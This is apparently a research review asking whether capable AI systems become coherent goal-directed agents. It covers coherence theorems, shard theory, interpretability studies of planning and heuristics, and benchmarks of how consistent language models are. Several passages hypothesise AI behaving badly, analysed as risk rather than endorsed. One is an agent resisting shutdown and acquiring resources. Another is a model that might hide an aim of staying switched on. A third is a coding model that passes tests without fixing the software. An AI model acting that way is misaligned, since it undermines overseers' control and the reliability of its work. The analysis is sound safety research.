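The first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the basket with more oranges, since the other basket was cheaper and would have left a dollar for more fruit. The second suggests the opposite. No utility function that always values more fruit fits both. So a shopper can fail this test, whereas Shah's construction fits any behavior. But the test works only because we assumed the shopper cares about fruit. If the shopper likes buying whichever fruit costs more, both purchases make sense.

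Shah agreed that the claim isn't empty when we know what a system would do under different conditions, which researchers can often find out for a particular system. But the general argument for AI risk is supposed to apply to systems that nobody has built yet, when all we know about them is that they will be highly intelligent.

Another proposal is to call a system goal-directed when treating it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot perfectly, and adding a model of the world and a utility function would only make the program longer. The easiest way to predict a chess program is usually to ask which moves would help it win. The proposal therefore counts the chess program as goal-directed and the robot as not, as we would want. Shah answered that efficiency depends on how much the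 observer knows. People who don't understand their laptops may find it easiest to suppose that the machine wants something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

### Thornley's objection: incomplete preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the first link. Writers on AI had often cited theorems as proof that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximizer or choose dominated strategies. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and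 transitive.

Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. An agent can fail to prefer either of two options because it is indifferent between them, or because it has what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two identical ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra dollar. Someone torn between a job abroad and a job near her parents may still be torn when the foreign employer adds $500 a year. If so, she has a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences, because if the two jobs had equal utility, the raise would make her prefer the job abroad.

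She is also vulnerable to a money pump. Let A be the foreign job with the raise, A− the same job without it, and B the job near home. She prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the others. Starting with A, she might switch to B and then to A−, since she doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−, and she would then have given up $500 a year for nothing.

Her preferences do not force her to make both trades. Thornley proposes that she follow a rule against choosing any option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, the rule excludes A−, so she keeps B. This does not violate her preferences, because she never preferred A− to B.

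The rule works more generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forced it to act against a preference. It would have to reject an option Y, because Y is worse than some option X it turned down earlier, and accept an option Z that is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. But when the agent was offered X, it would have foreseen that only worse options lay ahead, so it would have taken X. An agent that did not know which offers were coming might still lose, but Thornley would blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

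### What defenders answered

Part of the dispute that followed was about wording. Shah agreed with much of Thornley's reasoning but thought it unfair to say that no coherence theorems exist. He said that any plain-English summary of a theorem omits some conditions, and that a true version was available: an agent that has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies can be represented as an expected utility maximizer. Thornley accepted that version. They agreed that completeness is a separate assumption, but still differed over whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

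Other defenders found completeness a natural assumption for a powerful agent, and asked for a realistic example of a capable, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley and his supporters pointed to a market, whose traders may jointly refuse both a swap and its reverse. They also pointed to the effort of comparing every option with every other. An agent that hastily filled the gaps in its preferences to save effort might make them circular, and could then be exploited by the original money pump.

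The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, objected to the rule itself. When the woman in the example holds B and considers A−, she can no longer take the better foreign job, and he saw no reason why it should affect her choice between the two that remain. Thornley replied that Gustafsson was discussing what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI concerns what advanced systems will do. A system could follow the rule because it prevents losses, even if rationality doesn't require it, and might remember its past choices better than people do.

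This reply defeats the claim that capable agents *must* become expected utility maximizers, but it does not show that they will have gaps in their preferences, or that agents with gaps will adopt the rule. Thornley also acknowledged that following the rule makes an agent behave more and more like one with complete preferences. After giving up A for B, the woman acts as if she preferred B to A−. If she turned down enough options, she would act as though she could compare everything, although this might take a very long time or never happen.

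A gap can also leave the second link intact. An agent that cannot compare curing a disease with restoring a forest can still prefer having more money, because money would help with either project. A gap does matter if it lies between the outcome that a convergent means is supposed to secure and the one it is supposed to prevent. An agent with a gap between finishing its work and being switched off early need not use any resources to keep itself running.

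### Which components of unity each link needs

The money pump argument presupposes a single budget and preferences that last from one trade to the next. If separate departments made the trades from separate budgets, each might be satisfied with its own purchase, and perhaps nobody would notice how much the organization had lost overall. The first link, which is meant to establish consistent preferences, also requires some planning, since an agent has to recognize an avoidable loss before it will change its behavior.

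The second link requires an agent that plans by considering consequences and can carry out a single course of action. Its aims must concern the future and last long enough for it to act on them. Its preferences need to be consistent on only a few comparisons, such as whether more resources are better than fewer.

| Component | Capability to coherence | Coherence to convergent means |
|---|---|---|
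| A single decision | Needed, so that the losses fall on one agent | Needed to carry out the plan |
| Stable aims | Needed across the series of trades | Needed at first; the agent may then protect them |
| Consistent preferences | The conclusion | Needed only where the means are at stake |
| Planning by consequences | Needed to foresee and avoid losses | Needed throughout |

The second link can therefore hold for an agent that violates the axioms. Suppose an agent would rather build a hospital than a school, a school than a library, and a library than a hospital. It has no utility function over the three buildings, but all of them need land and money, so it has a reason to acquire both before it chooses which to build. Shah's twitching robot satisfies every axiom but has no reason to acquire anything, because it has no aim that land or money would serve.

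## The case that trained networks are bundles of contextual heuristics

The argument for convergent means assumes an agent that already has an aim and plans how to achieve it. Developers train a modern neural network by giving it tasks, scoring the results and letting an algorithm adjust its weights, without writing an aim into it. Critics think this process is likely to produce a large collection of contextual heuristics, which are learned rules that produce a behaviour when certain cues are present, without computing which action best serves a goal. The hide-and-seek agents were following such a rule if they grabbed blocks simply because blocks were within reach.

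### What reward strengthens

Reinforcement learning scores a network's actions and makes the computations behind high-scoring actions more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching a charger that always stands beside a red door at the north end of a building. "Head for the charger", "head for the red door" and "go north" all earn the same reward, so training may strengthen all three. If someone then moves the charger to the south end, the rules conflict, and the robot's behaviour depends on which rule the new surroundings trigger most strongly.

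*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

Mini and colleagues used three measures of distance to predict whether a network would go to the cheese in each of about 5,000 mazes. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese", so the network's choice depended partly on the maze's layout.

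The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice between the cheese and the corner, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. These distances can differ, since a wall can put cheese two squares away in a straight line but twenty steps away by the shortest path. A unified agent that valued both the cheese and the corner and disliked walking would also go to the cheese when it was near, but if it planned its route, it would count the steps. A network drawn to cheese by straight-line distance seems to be responding to a visual cue.

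### How shards form and bargain

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a general theory on this mechanism in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, explains that they regard human values as "shards". These are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, if someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the reward of the smile strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke.

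*Shard Theory* (Udell 2022) illustrates the process with a baby and a lollipop. With Turner and Pope's idea of bidding added, it goes roughly like this:

1. The baby moves at random until a lollipop happens to land on its tongue. The sugar sets off a built-in reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was computing shortly before.
2. One of those computations was a response to a bright red disc. It will run again when the baby sees another red disc, and otherwise stay inactive.
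3. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. The two join into a larger shard that more cues can activate.
4. Several shards may be active at once. Each makes the plans that used to lead to its own kind of reward more likely, which Turner and Pope compare to bidding.
5. Some shards grow large enough to draw on a detailed model of the world, including the effects of other shards. They can then bargain.

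Udell's example of bargaining is a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more selfish. He thinks this would be mysterious if she had one fixed utility function, since a lawyer's salary would serve her other goals. But an agent with a fixed utility function would also avoid experiences that might change its aims, as Bostrom argued. Udell's other example, a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding bars, is harder to explain with a fixed utility function.

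Bargaining between shards could produce something more unified, as a small calculation shows. Suppose one shard favours work, another favours leisure, and each scores four ways of spending an evening.

| Evening | Work shard | Leisure shard |
|---|---|---|
| Drift between the two | 3 | 3 |
| Work throughout | 10 | 0 |
| Rest throughout | 0 | 10 |
| Work until eight, then rest | 6 | 6 |

A fixed stopping time is better for both shards than drifting. If the shards have equal weight, it also gives the highest total, 12, so the person behaves like a maximizer of one blended utility function. Udell expects this result as negotiation between the shards approaches perfection. He describes shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent whose brain is too small to hold a complete one.

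The blend is stable only if the weights stay fixed. Suppose that sitting in an office triples the weight of the work shard. Working throughout now scores 3 × 10 = 30, and stopping at eight scores 3 × 6 + 6 = 24, so the person stays late. At home, the same person would have stopped at eight, as agreed. Bargaining can therefore make an agent's preferences consistent within each setting while its aims still change from one setting to another.

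Shard theory has a serious weakness. As *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* points out, nobody has a way to quantify its concepts, so its explanations are difficult to prove wrong. For example, whether a dieter eats a cake or leaves it, the theory can say that the shard favoring that choice won the bidding. Udell himself thought the theory would probably not work out. He could not explain, for instance, why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older.

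The theory also relies on a similarity between AI training and human learning within a lifetime, as the host of the podcast AXRP (2023) noted when he introduced an interview with Pope. Twin studies suggest that many human attitudes are partly heritable, which is a difficulty for a theory that emphasizes experience. This is less of a problem for artificial networks, which usually begin training with random weights.

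### Three readings of "bundle of heuristics"

People who call a network a bundle of heuristics may be making any of these claims:

- The network has no explicit goal. Cues trigger behaviour, and nothing inside represents an outcome that the behaviour is meant to bring about.
- The network has many goals. It represents several outcomes and can work towards each of them.
- The network's goals change with context or persona. A language model told to play a ruthless trader may plan for profit, while the same weights, told to play an auditor, may plan to expose the trader.

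The argument that agents with different goals will seek the same means does not apply to a network with no explicit goal, just as it does not apply to Shah's twitching robot. Such a network could still be dangerous. If training rewarded it for taking control of computers in some settings, similar cues might trigger the same behaviour elsewhere.

Having many goals weakens the argument least, because a unified agent can also have several, and more resources would help with most of them.

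A model whose goals change with context lacks stable aims but may still be able to plan. A model playing a trader, for example, has a reason to gather money while it plays that part. Once its instructions change, it may have no reason to keep the money or protect the trader's aims. But any bank transfers it made remain in place, so even a brief goal can have lasting effects.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the maze network and found evidence against the claim that it had no explicit goal. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, or grids of internal values, tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11 per cent if it was in the same place.

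The researchers could often send the network towards an empty square of their choosing by raising one internal value out of 32,768. The network sometimes failed to go to the false target, as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese, and moving the real cheese redirected it more effectively than editing all 11 channels. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese.

These results fit the claim that goals change with context better than they fit the other two claims. They do not establish that the network planned, because a simple rule for moving towards a marked square could use the same channels. The network is also tiny by current standards, with 3.5 million parameters.

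### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The best evidence for heuristics in language models comes from arithmetic. Children learn to solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" by subtracting column by column and borrowing where necessary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models as they completed short prompts of this kind, to find out whether they had learned such a procedure or had memorized the answers.

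They found neither. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer, accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Many responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range.

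Rules this crude can still pick out one number. Suppose one rule adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer ending in 8, and a third to every answer from 140 to 160. The correct answer, 158, gets three points, and no other number gets more than two.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to a pattern of this sort. To test whether the patterns mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, which cut accuracy on the relevant problems by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell no further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. In a separate model whose training history was public, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero even early in training, which suggests that the heuristics were the main method from the start.

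The researchers chose the patterns themselves, so they may have missed a more general method that people would not recognize. The models they studied also processed numbers up to several hundred as single units, which makes column-by-column subtraction difficult. But in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published similar findings for a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it added 36 and 59 and found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit.

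This evidence shows how a model gets an answer, but it shows little about what the model aims at. A shopkeeper who adds up prices with memorized shortcuts can still devote his life to profit. The arithmetic evidence does show that skilled behaviour need not come from one general procedure, which weakens any inference from a model's skill to a planner inside it.

### Look-ahead in chess, Sokoban and verse

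Chess is a good place to look for planning because researchers know what planning in chess involves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The researchers removed that program, so any look-ahead had to happen within the network.

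The researchers used chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Leela only had to choose the first move. The researchers made a small change to the board and recorded the network's internal values. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing its values for one square with the recorded ones.

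Changing the values for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct opening move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the opening move, the equivalent fall was from 50 to about 37 per cent. A simple classifier could also identify the player's second move from the internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

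Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they chose positions where look-ahead was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play. It also found that the network's look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another.

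The evidence from Sokoban goes further, because researchers changed an agent's plan and its behaviour followed. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how the game works. From the agent's internal activations, they could predict for each square whether it would later step there or push a box away, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a route.

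Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's internal values to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. When they edited the final layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 28 and 4 per cent of cases respectively. The agent's predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made it wait before moving, as one would expect if it were improving a plan.

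Lindsey and colleagues found planning over a shorter distance in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" internally before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

### Planners made of heuristics, and planners among them

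Simple heuristics can combine to form a planner, so a network made of heuristics may also plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network trained to play Sokoban does this. Some of the network's connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Where the path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that the path can take another route. Each operation is local and mechanical, but together they search for a route, test it and revise it.

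Many planners, including people, may be made of parts that do not plan, as individual neurons presumably do not. Showing that a network consists of heuristics therefore does not show that it cannot plan. Critics of the coherent-agent assumption need the stronger claim that the heuristics do not combine to produce planning, at least outside familiar situations.

A network can also contain a planner that does not control the final choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) re-examined Leela on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions seem to get lost inside the network. It repeated Jenner's tests to see whether look-ahead had failed on these puzzles or had worked normally and been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override look-ahead. An observer who saw only the losing move might conclude that Leela had not looked ahead.

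Finding a planner in a network therefore shows that the network plans by consequences, but not whether it has the other three components of unity. Leela still makes a single decision, since it outputs one set of move probabilities, but the look-ahead inside it is only one influence on that decision. Looking ahead on a chessboard also doesn't give Leela any aim outside chess.

The chess and Sokoban networks are small and specialized, and most of the language models in the arithmetic study date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models seem human and show little sign of maximizing anything because they learned by imitating people. But it warns that reasoning models, which developers train to reach correct answers through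 long chains of reasoning, may "swerve back" towards the optimizers of the older arguments. It supports its claim that language models aren't maximizers partly by saying that it is hard to imagine one obsessively recounting paperclips, which is weak evidence about what more training would do.

A model that writes out its reasoning also has less need for a planner inside the network. It can write a list of steps, carry out the next one, check the result and revise the list. Each stage could rely on a learned habit, such as rereading the list after every error, and the process as a whole would still be planning based on consequences.

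Such a system's success on long plans depends heavily on how reliable its habits are. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the system cannot repair mistakes, a plan of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in the habits could therefore make what looked like a jumble of habits look like a capable planner, without any new mechanism.

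### Circuits and bureaus

The maze network that walked to an empty corner resembles the organizations in Allison's organizational model. Like the Soviet crews who left their launch sites uncamouflaged, it was following a routine that suited familiar conditions. An observer who looked for one purpose behind everything either system did would have been misled.

The likeness between governments and networks is weaker where officials have interests of their own, like the CIA deputy who was reluctant to pass on McCone's telegrams. No one has shown that the channels that track cheese in the maze network have interests that would lead them to hide information or resist retraining. A training algorithm can also adjust every circuit in a network to improve one score, whereas no government can rewrite all its ministries in this way. Governments and networks both have many parts, but that alone does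 not justify applying models of logrolling and vetoes to networks.

Shard theorists would object that a large enough shard might have interests in the relevant sense. Udell expects such shards to scheme against one another, much as departments do. The experiments on mazes, arithmetic, chess and Sokoban found nothing like this. Researchers could test the idea by looking for a circuit that steers a network away from situations that would activate a competing circuit, even when avoiding them lowers the network's reward. If such circuits exist, competition among shards resembles bureaucratic bargaining much more closely than it now appears to.

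## How coherent language models are when measured

A network's choices could be consistent or inconsistent whether it plans or relies on heuristics. Researchers can test a language model's consistency without looking inside it, by asking it many related questions and checking whether its answers fit together. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Some concluded that large models have developed coherent values, while others found that even the best models contradict themselves.

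In these tests, a model "prefers" an option if it picks that option more often than the alternative.

### Preferences between outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues began the recent debate with *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, on subjects ranging from personal finances to global politics. A utility function could represent the choices, which were also largely transitive and stable when the researchers repeated the questions. Larger and more capable models were more coherent, so the researchers concluded that values emerge in language models as they grow.

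This is evidence of consistent preferences because a utility function over a fixed list of outcomes, unlike Shah's construction, does not fit every possible set of choices. But the function describes only the outcomes on the list, and forecasters usually want to know what a model will do in untested cases.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences carried over to new cases. They reasoned that improving an option should not make it less attractive. If a model prefers the partial recovery of an endangered species to a new trade agreement, it should also prefer the species' full recovery to that agreement. If it prefers the agreement to full recovery, but also prefers full recovery to partial recovery, its preferences are circular and a trader could use it as a money pump.

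The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, turn each of 146 outcomes from the earlier list into a ladder of seven statements, running from the least to the most desirable version, with the original in the middle. Human reviewers flagged ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the order was clear, which left 100 ladders. The researchers then asked models to choose between each statement on a ladder and each of the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair, swapping the order of the two options half the time. A model passes for a given ladder and outside statement if it picks each rung at least as often as every rung below it.

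The average pass rate across 16 versions and settings of the models was 59.5 per cent. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. The models picked the better of two statements from the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time, so they had not misread the ladders.

These pass rates make the models look more erratic than they were. A ladder has six steps, and a model fails if it dips even slightly at any of them. A model that got each step right 92 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only about 61 per cent of the time (0.92⁶). Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a curve that never falls to each model's choices. On average, it explained about 93 per cent of the variation, so the models mostly moved in the right direction, with local reversals.

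The test also makes it hard to rank the models, because a flat line passes. A model that always picks the outside statement, however good the alternative becomes, gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so part of its high score may come from indifference to the changes. A version of GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent. For this model the researchers read off exact probabilities instead of counting choices, so dips too small to alter a count could have made it fail. A curve that never falls fitted this model's choices almost as well as it fitted those of any other model.

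Six models took the test both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for every model except GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They admit that the effect of size is hard to isolate, because companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, and they suspect that this training makes the small models more coherent.

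The researchers found the fewest reversals on questions about life and species, and many on religion and personal freedom. They suggest the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the final set contained only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom, so a few badly chosen statements could have produced the same result.

Ajayi and colleagues left the original list's categories for power-seeking and self-preservation out of the ladders because the outcomes in those categories already varied by degree. This is the biggest gap for the argument about power-seeking, because the argument for convergent means depends on comparisons between those outcomes.

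### Preferences between investments

Consistency is easier to check in investment choices because the options come with exact numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, with each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The models had to answer A or B, with no reasoning.

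A language model produces text one piece at a time. Before each piece it computes a score, called a logit, for every piece it could produce next, and a fixed rule turns these scores into probabilities. At the standard setting, the rule implies that

log (probability of A ÷ probability of B) = logit of A − logit of B

The gap between two logits therefore shows which option a model favours and how strongly. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly in seven models with public weights. They asked five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same questions repeatedly and estimated the probabilities from the answers.

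The models did well by the usual standards of economics. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Circular preferences were rare, and even the least consistent model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, avoided them in about 86 per cent of the cases that tested for them.

Every model was also averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each model's preferences by the formula

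value = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. By the formula, this is enough for the two models to choose differently between the following portfolios:

| Portfolio | Return | Standard deviation | Value at β = 0.0031 | Value at β = 0.0114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 15% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
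| Y | 12% | 30% | 8.8 | 0.1 |

The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. In one test, A and B stood for the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would pick each letter half the time. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite picked the same letter almost every time. Most models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means equal treatment, and the best, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.84.

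Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from most of their other results by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the two. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 1 logit and is biased towards the letter A by 3 logits. When X is option A, the gap in favour of A is 3 + 1 = 4, and the model picks X about 98 per cent of the time. When Y is option A, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2, and the model picks Y about 88 per cent of the time. Half the difference between the gaps is 1, which recovers the preference for X. But someone who asked only once would usually have received whichever portfolio was listed first.

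The high consistency scores describe the model's preferences after this correction, but a user who asks a question once gets the uncorrected choice. Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias has little economic importance because it determines the choice only when two options are nearly equal in value. That is right if the preference is strong. For example, the model above would pick X in either order if its preference were worth 5 logits.

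Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change how a model compares the original two, but it did for every model. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds between the original two.

The study therefore finds fairly consistent preferences within one narrow subject, though their strength depends on how the question is presented. It covers only answers given without reasoning, and it leaves open whether the same preferences would survive longer deliberation or appear outside finance.

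### Probabilities and sure losses

An expected utility maximizer needs coherent probabilities as well as coherent preferences. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against someone who holds those probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to measure coherence. They treated a model's stated probabilities as prices at which it would buy or sell bets, and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee.

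In one especially inconsistent case, a model put the chance that a share would fall by up to one standard deviation the next day at 0.4000. It put the chance of a rise of less than one standard deviation at 0.3833. When asked about the whole range in a separate session, it said 0.8167. A trader could buy a $1 ticket on each narrow range and sell the model a $1 ticket on the whole range:

- cost of the two narrow tickets: 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833
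- income from the wide ticket: 0.8167

The trader keeps $0.0334. If the share falls anywhere in the range, one narrow ticket pays the trader $1 and the trader owes the model $1. If it falls outside, neither owes the other anything.

Dividing the profit by the three tickets gives 0.0111 per ticket, which is Andrews and Sarkar's measure. It is also the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. Raising each of the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and cutting the highest by the same amount makes the two lower ones sum to the highest.

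The test used 100 combinations of a share and a date, and asked 15 models about 14 events for each, with every question in a separate session. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of about 0.002 per ticket. The average for Mistral Small 3.2 was about 0.2, which means that at least one forecast in a typical set would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Even 0.002 was too large to be a rounding error, because the models gave their forecasts to four decimal places.

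The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow is coherent and almost certainly wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events together removed nearly all the inconsistency, which suggests that the model could make its forecasts agree when it produced them together. Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less consistent, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. A person's admittedly uninformed hunch that the probability was about 70 per cent had one of the largest effects.

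Repeating the questions and averaging the answers reduced the contradictions only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical across all five attempts and so contradicted each other in the same way each time. A government would have a similar problem if its general staff and foreign ministry gave steady but conflicting estimates of the danger of war and never compared them.

All the forecasts were of share prices, and only one model was tested with different wordings. Another model might be more or less sensitive to wording about coffee.

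### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model fails at a task, it may fail in the same way every time or differently at each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know which kind of failure dominates as models become more capable and tasks become longer. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance.

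Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the model that always answers 12 and 1 for the model that alternates. Because it is a share of the error, it can rise even as a model improves:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75 |

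The stronger model's total error is a fifth of the weaker model's, and its answers scatter less. Its error-incoherence is three times as high only because its bias is lower by a larger proportion than its scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to questions about AI safety. The researchers used versions of the formula suited to each kind of answer.

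Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led the models to reason longer or take more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This does not establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model with no clear answer may both write more and give a different answer each time.

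One of the safety questions was about being disconnected, and Sonnet 4 answered it differently on nearly every attempt. An agent with a settled aim of staying switched on would presumably answer more consistently, unless it had a reason to hide that aim. The paper gives this case as an illustration, so the case shows little about how common such inconsistency is.

On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both kinds of question.

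In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate each step of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, since the networks only copied another program's steps on a simple mathematical problem.

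Averaging several attempts lowers the variance without changing the bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged up to 32 at a time, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged. For the stronger model in the table, averaging three attempts would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. This works for quiz answers, but a system cannot average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

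### What error-incoherence leaves out

The paper predicts that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. It adds the caveat that bias includes both the gap between a model's behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind.

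They worry that such a gap, where it exists, would come to dominate the error as models improve. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may become extremely reliable at passing them without fixing the software. If this gap and variance each contribute 0.05 to the error, error-incoherence is 0.5. If better training cuts the variance to 0.005 but still rewards the wrong thing, error-incoherence falls to about 0.09, and the model more consistently passes tests without fixing the software.

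Critics objected online that readers would misunderstand the paper's technical term. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, though nobody would call it a coherent agent. The measure also doesn't test whether a model's preferences are circular or its probabilities add up. One author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

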